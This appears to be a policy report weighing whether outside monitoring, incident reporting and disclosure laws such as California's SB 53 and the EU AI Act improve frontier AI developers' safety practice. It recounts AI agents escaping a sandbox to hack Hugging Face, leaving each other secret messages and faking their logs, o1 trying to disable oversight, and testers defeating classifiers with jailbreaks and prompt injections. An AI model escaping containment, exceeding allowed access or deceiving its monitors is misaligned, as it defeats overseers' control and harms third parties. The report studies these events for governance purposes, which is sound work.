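# Whether external monitoring and reporting duties improve AI developers' safety practice

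## What the duties are and how their effects can be measured

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. For most of their history they regulated themselves, writing their own safety rules and checking their own compliance. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since added duties to publish information, file reports and allow outside scrutiny. Similar reforms for doctors, auditors, pilots, banks and nuclear operators have already raised the question of whether such duties improve safety or mainly create paperwork.

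Under self-regulation a developer typically publishes a safety framework, a document that states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. With each new model comes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some of what developers put in these cards is unflattering. OpenAI disclosed in its card for o1, a model from 2024, that the model attempted to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of the tests that led it to expect a shutdown, an example that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take up in their advice to the state's governor. Developers have also invited testers of their own choosing. For a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared internal documents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered its questions, according to Charnock, Moreno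 and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

In all of this, the developer decided what to test, what to publish and whom to let in, and the results were patchy. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, scores developers on reports they submit themselves. Its scores for openness, which predate the new laws, averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how developers reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects in the world.

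These measures fall into three kinds. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish safety plans, test results or performance data. An incident-reporting duty requires it to tell an authority about specified failures within a set time, as California's SB 53 does for "critical safety incidents". External monitoring means inspection, audit or evaluation by people outside the organisation. It can go as far as placing evaluators inside a developer, with access to its systems and staff. The developer reports on itself under the first two kinds, while outsiders examine it directly under the third.

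### The case for the duties

Outsiders with enough access to a system find some of the flaws that the staff who built it overlook. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the automatic filters that guard a model. The testers got past them with prompt injections (instructions smuggled into the text that a model reads), ciphers, and universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on almost any request). The companies then used the findings to strengthen their defences. Charnock and colleagues also report that a METR researcher found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. But the companies granted this access voluntarily, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a law compels a reluctant developer to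 grant it.

External monitoring is supposed to work as a deterrent because people who expect an outsider to look will take more care beforehand. As evidence, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 work by Vinten and others, which found that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. That is thin support for a claim about companies racing to build frontier models. Charnock and colleagues also expect rivalry to help, since a developer may want to look best in class once a competitor has publicly shown better practice. Bommasani and colleagues add that publishing practices and having them independently verified would lower a company's legal risk if the practices are sound and raise it if they are suspect.

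Shared learning is a separate benefit of reporting, and it does not depend on fear of punishment. When a company has a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, only that company can learn from it unless others hear about it. If every developer reports to one authority, that authority can see patterns that no single company could, and can also find out where its own powers fall short. Bommasani and colleagues make roughly this case for what they call adverse event reporting, arguing that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious failure.

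Finally, there are commitments that outsiders can check. A promise in a safety framework is more useful when someone can compare it with what the developer later did. Bommasani and colleagues support this with historical examples. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Tobacco companies similarly distorted the evidence on their own products. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but insufficient, and that somebody independent has to verify what a company claims, an approach they call "trust but verify". The examples do show the harm that commercial secrecy can do, but it is a conjecture that outside assessors would have changed the outcome, and they present it as one.

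### The case against

The objections predate AI. In the 1990s Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described the spread of auditing far beyond company accounts in his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*. Writing in The Independent, he called for "a better balance between doing and policing", with more weight on public, local and face-to-face accountability and less on formal external audit.

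The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan sharpened this complaint in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They define safety work as activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, inductions, audits and the tabulation of injury statistics. The safety of work is the actual prevention of injury. Safety work may contribute to it, but only through several steps, any of which can fail. In an AI company, a system card would count as safety work, while the ability to stop a model that has begun to attack somebody's computers would be part of the safety of work.

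The link can fail through displacement, where compliance work takes time or attention from work that reduces risk. Rae argued this to a forum of workplace inspectors in a talk with Provan (Provan and Rae (2020), *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*). He said that an organisation has a limited number of people and hours for safety, so time spent proving safety to a regulator is taken from managing it. He had seen supervisors go from spending their whole day with their crews to spending half of it on the next day's paperwork, much of it safety paperwork. He gave no figures for how many supervisors this affected or what happened to injuries. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019)), an observational study, offers some support. The safety professionals it followed concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and social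 activity. They found physical safety work hard to do within their organisations, and often could not say what a given task was for.

How much time a duty takes from other work depends on what it requires, and the reports that are easiest for developers to produce may also be the least informative for regulators. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how the models they use internally score on two standard tests of research and programming skill. They consider the burden modest because developers already publish such scores for major releases. But they concede that the best models may score near the top of the scale on these tests, which would make the results less informative.

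The second danger is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation meets the form of a rule without changing its practice. Provan's example in the Provan and Rae talk was the "Take 5", a short hazard check that a crew makes before starting a job. Once a company requires a written record, he said, the apprentice sits in the truck and fills in the form while the rest of the crew sets up, and then everyone initials it. Rae and Provan argue that this persists because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. They still see a purpose in such work, because an organisation that could not convince outsiders of its safety would be unable to operate.

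AI developers also have room to comply without changing their practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including its use in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what information about internal use the description should contain. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement with a paragraph of generalities.

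People may also practise defensively, acting to avoid blame rather than to get the best result. In later work, which LSE's *The risk management of everything* summarises, Power saw professions, insurers and government agencies that exist partly to handle risks for others turning towards their own risks of responsibility, blame and financial penalty. Such defensiveness directly affects incident reporting. Field workers at one company told Provan that they would "only ever report things that we can't hide", meaning broken equipment that an engineer was bound to find. A system that receives only these reports collects failures that somebody would have discovered anyway and omits near misses, which are the more valuable reports.

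These critics object to demands for proof when nobody has shown that the proof makes work safer, but none of them wants to abolish inspection. Provan told inspectors to keep enforcing harnesses for work at height, air tests in confined spaces and props for deep trenches, because long experience of injuries and deaths had justified those controls. Rae warned that when a state regulator steps back, private auditors demand more paperwork than the state did. The AI duties are too new for anyone to have shown much about whether the proof they require improves safety.

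### O'Neill on accountability and trust

Supporters of the duties usually promise trust as well as safety. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that the wrong sort of accountability damages both. Britain had spent two decades subjecting teachers, doctors, police officers and social workers to targets, audits and league tables. By their own standards, she said, these measures should have revived public trust, but reports of mistrust had grown instead.

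Part of her explanation is that managers choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and the indicators then steer the work. For example, schools have a reason to pick an exam board with easier papers even when its syllabus is worse. Professionals who must compile evidence against every possible complaint have less time for patients and pupils, and begin to practise defensively. The systems are said to serve the public, but the accounts go to regulators, departments and funders. She adds that people who know everything they write will become public may distort the truth, and that readers given large amounts of material they cannot check have no better grounds for trust than before. In her view, the threat to trust is deception rather than secrecy.

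It follows that people should aim to trust those who are reliable, honest and competent, rather than simply to trust more, and that institutions should work on being trustworthy. O'Neill therefore called for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some margin to govern themselves and give an account of their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge it. For AI developers, this favours well-informed evaluators over long public documents, so it is more an argument about which duties to impose than an argument against having any.

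The presenter of BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), who had once been one of these inspectors, replied within days and defended the culture of accountability outright. The defence has some support, because O'Neill's evidence on trust is weaker than her account of perverse incentives. She warned that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust, and that nobody knows whether professionals had become less trustworthy. If she is right, the growth in reported mistrust cannot show that accountability failed. The polls would look much the same if inspection had improved schools and hospitals while also exposing more of their failures, as it may have done.

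### Four things to measure

The dispute is about how the duties affect harm, safety practice, staff time and public trust. A duty can improve one of these and worsen another, so a study that measures only one does little to settle the dispute.

Harm matters most and is the hardest to observe. The worst accidents that AI could cause are rare or have not happened, so researchers count lesser incidents and near misses, usually by the number of reports. That number equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff notice and the share of those that they report. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in a year. Its staff notice half of them and report a quarter of those, so the authority receives 5 reports. The next year, after a reporting duty comes into force, the developer has 30 incidents. Staff notice 75% of them and report 80% of those, so the authority receives 30 × 0.75 ×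 0.80 = 18 reports. Reports have more than tripled even though incidents have fallen by a quarter, so someone who saw only the reports could wrongly conclude that the duty had failed.

Reports can also fall without any improvement in safety. If there are still 40 incidents and staff still notice 20, but fear leads them to report only a tenth of those, the authority receives 2 reports and the developer looks safer than before. To tell these cases apart, someone has to estimate how many incidents occurred and what share staff noticed, for example by searching the same records a second time. Suppose that in the first year an outside team searches the developer's logs and finds 12 incidents, 6 of which staff had noticed. Staff then seem to catch about half of all incidents, so the 20 they noticed imply about 40 in total. This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend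 to find the same conspicuous failures, the estimate will be too low.

Safety practice is easier to observe, provided the observer looks beyond documents. Charnock and colleagues list some usable questions, such as what share of the changes to a training system a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make its models fool the software that monitors them. The rate at which test attacks get past the monitor is a much closer measure of the safety of work than a monitoring policy, which is safety work.

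Displacement can be measured in staff time. Suppose, as a second invented example, that a developer has 50 safety staff and a new duty takes 10 of them for compliance. To break even, the other 40 must achieve what 50 did, so each must achieve 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 times as much. Rae's supervisors, who lost half their day, would have to be twice as effective in the remaining half. These figures apply if compliance work reduces no risk at all. If it is half as useful as ordinary safety work, the 10 contribute as much as 5 would have, and the figure for the other 40 drops to 45 ÷ 40, or about 1.13. Whether staff can become that much more effective depends on what the duty gives them in return. A report from another company about an attack that nobody had thought of might save months of work, but a template to fill in every quarter will not. A developer can also hire 10 more people, which makes the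 cost financial, although the attention of senior researchers is harder to buy.

Public trust is the hardest of the four to interpret. Surveys record what people say, but O'Neill preferred to look at what they do. People who really distrust tap water, for example, boil it or buy bottled water. She accepted that when people have no choice, their behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. This is largely the case with AI because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, individuals cannot opt out of its effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on surveys, and a rise in trust is good news only if the developer has earned it. If a duty exposes real faults and people come to trust the developer less, their trust is better placed than it was before.

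## California's incident-reporting law and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. California's incident-reporting duty had been in force since January, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the break-in. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether reporting makes developers safer, but better evidence about whether legislators can define which incidents should be reported before the first serious ones occur.

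### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, adds a revenue test of $500 million a year to this definition, but the statute uses that test only to define a "large" frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, although the act's fines apply only to large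 ones.

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
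- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

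A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form is short and asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES is only required to review those from developers.

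SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. The law mostly affects whether developers report the incidents they have noticed. It leaves detection largely to each developer's framework, which must describe how the company identifies incidents.

Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer names another reasonable schedule. They could be useful, since the Hugging Face agents were in internal testing, but they contain the developer's own judgement of its risks.

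Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public does not see them. The news organisation CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would receive the incident reports, possibly with redactions. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send legislators and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without trade secrets or details that would endanger security. Because so few companies train frontier models, Cal OES may have to remove a lot of detail to stop readers from guessing which company had an incident.

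A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, one such penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objected that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does try to encourage whistleblowers by barring developers from retaliating against staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation.

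### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped to the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems because they had inferred that the answers to their test might be there. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Politico figures quoted by the California State Assembly. The models reached some internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

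OpenAI published its report on the hack in August, as did METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had given access. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarised their findings. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

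METR and Redwood worked within limits that OpenAI had set. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the fault. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it offers very little evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June and whom they told, which is the question that matters most for a reporting duty.

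### Why the state required no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said that what the state knew about the incidents came from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan later asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow did not answer directly, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53.

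Under three of the four definitions this is easy to defend. No published account describes anyone stealing or altering OpenAI's weights. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents did escape OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, although John Lindsay, who represented the company at the hearing, would not give a legal classification while its investigation continued. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the behaviours listed under catastrophic harm, but nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The more natural reading of that definition is that the catastrophe has to happen, which is also the reading used in the briefing paper for legislators. A lawyer could argue instead that the definition depends on the risk of such damage, so that a smaller loss arising from the same risk would qualify.

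The deception definition is much harder to dismiss because it does not require an injury. Agents that fake their own activity logs deceive the developer that relies on those logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion better fits an April experiment at Anthropic, in which an early version of its Mythos model broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to.

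The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that it did not, because the test used a prototype with reduced safeguards in conditions its customers never encounter. But Lindsay himself told the committee that the incident was a real example of AI carrying out a complete cyberattack autonomously. The statute does not define how large an increase must be to count as material, and the developer makes the first judgement.

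In her exchange with Snow, Bauer-Kahan listed the tests as computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars of damage, and Snow did not mention deception. He was speaking more than two weeks before METR published its findings about the faked logs. Cal OES did not publicly change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law's purpose fairly, but it does not explain why this incident did not meet the deception test.

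### What prompted each disclosure

The public first learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, and OpenAI said five days later that the agent was its own. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, a legal briefing, reports OpenAI's statement that it learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says OpenAI's security team detected the unusual activity itself. These accounts may both be true if OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity but did not connect it to an attack on another company. Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the preceding weeks and failed to remedy it in time, which fits this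 explanation.

A 15-day limit would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement. An earlier report of the irregular activity in May might have made a difference, because that activity was a near miss, or the start of one. SB 53's only category for near misses is its deception definition.

Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the company to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had reached the internet through a connection left open by an outside company that ran the tests, not by escaping from a sandbox. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, and the organisations had names similar to those of the tests' invented targets. Anthropic stopped the testing, notified the organisations, asked an outside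 group to review the cases and published them on 30 July. Guru said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which puts it outside SB 53's mandatory reporting.

Meta disclosed a similar breach within days. Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover these cases either, according to Mission Local.

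OpenAI was slower to report the access to Australia's Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. The access took place in June, and OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A 15-day limit would have expired before then unless OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. The delay is hard to reconcile with the openness that Lindsay had promised legislators on 10 August, though he was speaking about Hugging Face. The dates do not show what prompted OpenAI to tell Australia.

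Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day report would have gone to California. The act does not require a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into, which has the most urgent need to know. Other laws partly address this. According to Mondaq, the duties to report breaches of personal data in Britain and the EU are the same whether the attacker is a person or an agent. However, those duties fall on the victim, and only after it has noticed the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU's AI law, but that future incidents may not be.

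Most of these incidents came to light because of a victim's announcement, a rival's example or a news investigation, and none because of California's reporting duty. The developers that came forward deserve some credit. But as KQED pointed out in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, the other developers' silence did not mean that they had none. Branch (2026) similarly complains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers still largely decide how to disclose incidents and what outsiders learn.

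### What the companies changed

OpenAI first halted the evaluations involved. Lindsay said the company had then redesigned its testing environment, tightened the isolation of its models and improved its monitoring. He said it was restarting tests only when it was satisfied with their security. Anthropic ran only evaluations without open internet access while it built monitoring for the rest.

The changes then spread from testing to training. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release, and that the company's largest planned training run remained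 on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time also pausing all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent in training that got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Whichever account is right, the July repairs had not solved the problem.

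*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lindsay added that the company's evaluation research, which is itself safety work, had suffered. This resembles displacement, but the time went on repairing the environment where the failure had occurred, not on complying with a reporting duty. Such repairs are much closer to what Rae and Provan call the safety of work than to filling in forms.

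SB 53's reporting duty cannot have caused the changes, since the state held that it did not apply. Other legal pressure may have contributed. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand from 15 states on 3 August. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the states told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the hack. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August as part of a consumer-protection investigation. OpenAI had stopped the relevant tests before the states' demand, and it announced its pause in training in mid-August, between the demand and the subpoena. By then it also faced bad publicity and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered.

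### Whether a report would have helped anyone

AI Central's September commentary, *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, makes a reasonable objection to the whole approach. The break-in happened because OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a faulty environment with its safety systems switched off. Testing standards, audits and incident reports do not improve a sandbox's design or fix flaws in its software. AI Central infers that the proposals are not mainly meant to prevent the next escape, and suspects that large developers favour rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

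An incident report can help developers other than the one that had the accident. Another developer's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search its logs, where it found a different fault in a different environment, run by a contractor. Anthropic then stopped the tests. This is the best evidence from 2026 that reporting can improve safety practice, and it is the shared learning that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for. However, it is a single case, in which Anthropic was willing to look. More information does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. OpenAI had warning signs in its own records from May and still failed to prevent the July attack.

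But the report that helped Anthropic was public. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have heard about the incident for months. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not expressly provide for warning other developers. The annual summary will go to legislators and the governor with the identifying details removed. OpenAI told the hearing that it had begun sharing what it had learned with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, which was its own choice. A state that wants developers to learn from one another's accidents would need a quick way to circulate the technical lesson, even if it kept the company's name secret.

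### Efforts to widen the duty

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack that did less than a billion dollars of damage. She thought the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful than anything the law would produce. Snow replied that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if any needed changing. His office had briefed developers on their duties and was drafting procedures for handling reports. Guru questioned the computing-power threshold that defines a frontier model, because less capable models were now doing dangerous things too.

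Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to set stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of the summer's incidents had triggered the existing law.

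Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI can absorb the costs but smaller competitors might not be able to. OpenAI may well benefit from this, and the request also helps its reputation, but neither makes the proposal a bad one. Monitoring would help staff notice a larger share of incidents, which SB 53 does little to achieve. Monitoring alone would not make the Hugging Face break-in reportable. Legislators would have to lower the harm threshold or add a category such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. They would also have to avoid requiring so many trivial reports that the state cannot handle them, a problem for the authorities that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

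SB 53 itself contains a precedent for a slightly lower bar. Its whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident separately, and includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that damages property without hurting anyone. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but does not affect what developers must report.

New York and Illinois have passed laws that Snow called very similar to California's. The Illinois law is distinctive in requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York's reporting rule differs mainly in its shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News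 reported in October 2026. A shorter deadline matters only for incidents that meet the law's definition, so a state that copied California's definitions would have the same gap.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress the same week that OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. HotHardware reports that the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but with much larger penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the stronger bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it.

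Enforcement has so far relied on other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, lists consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights among the state laws he was watching. Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, reached during its 2025 restructuring, that includes security commitments.

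Newsom signed two further AI bills in September, which created a state framework for independent audits. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, that California still had to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. Cal OES's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. If the agency applies the threshold as it did in August, the summary will leave out the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

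## Published safety frameworks once the law enforces them

SB 53's incident reporting missed the break-ins of 2026, but most of the act concerns the safety frameworks that developers were already publishing voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer for breaking its framework. The European Commission gained wider powers over advanced models in August. Developers in both places still write most of the promises that the law enforces, so they have a reason to make fewer promises as well as to keep the ones they make.

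### What California requires

California law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

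Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only give basic details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so companies that already published thorough cards had little to add. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years.

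The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption does not cover failing to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore be liable for failing to follow it, even if its statements about compliance were exempt.

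The act requires a framework to describe how the company approaches each subject, but it sets no minimum strength for safeguards and no limit on acceptable risk. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

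### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, although Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

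The Code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. A signatory must define tiers of risk, justify the level of risk it will accept, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach a higher tier. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has followed the framework and record any breaches and the reasons for them. California requires no such record. An honest record would be very useful to a regulator, but the developer is again reporting on itself.

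The public sees less of this than it does in California, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. That fits O'Neill's preference for expert judges over long public documents, but the AI Office needs enough experts to do the judging. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

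Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission nevertheless says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when those are not enough.

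The Commission used those powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, which fits the earlier date better. In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model.

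The Commission did not name the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that these two companies received requests about the summer's break-ins after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. If the Euronews report is right, the requests show that a regulator can ask for more than a company chooses to publish. Cal OES did not do this through SB 53. It is not publicly known whether the answers led either company to change anything.

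The other set of requests is more informative about disclosure duties in general. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. By then, the duty to publish had existed for a year without enforcement. Some of these companies may not have had to comply yet, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. Even so, the number suggests that many companies do little about a disclosure duty until somebody asks.

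### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

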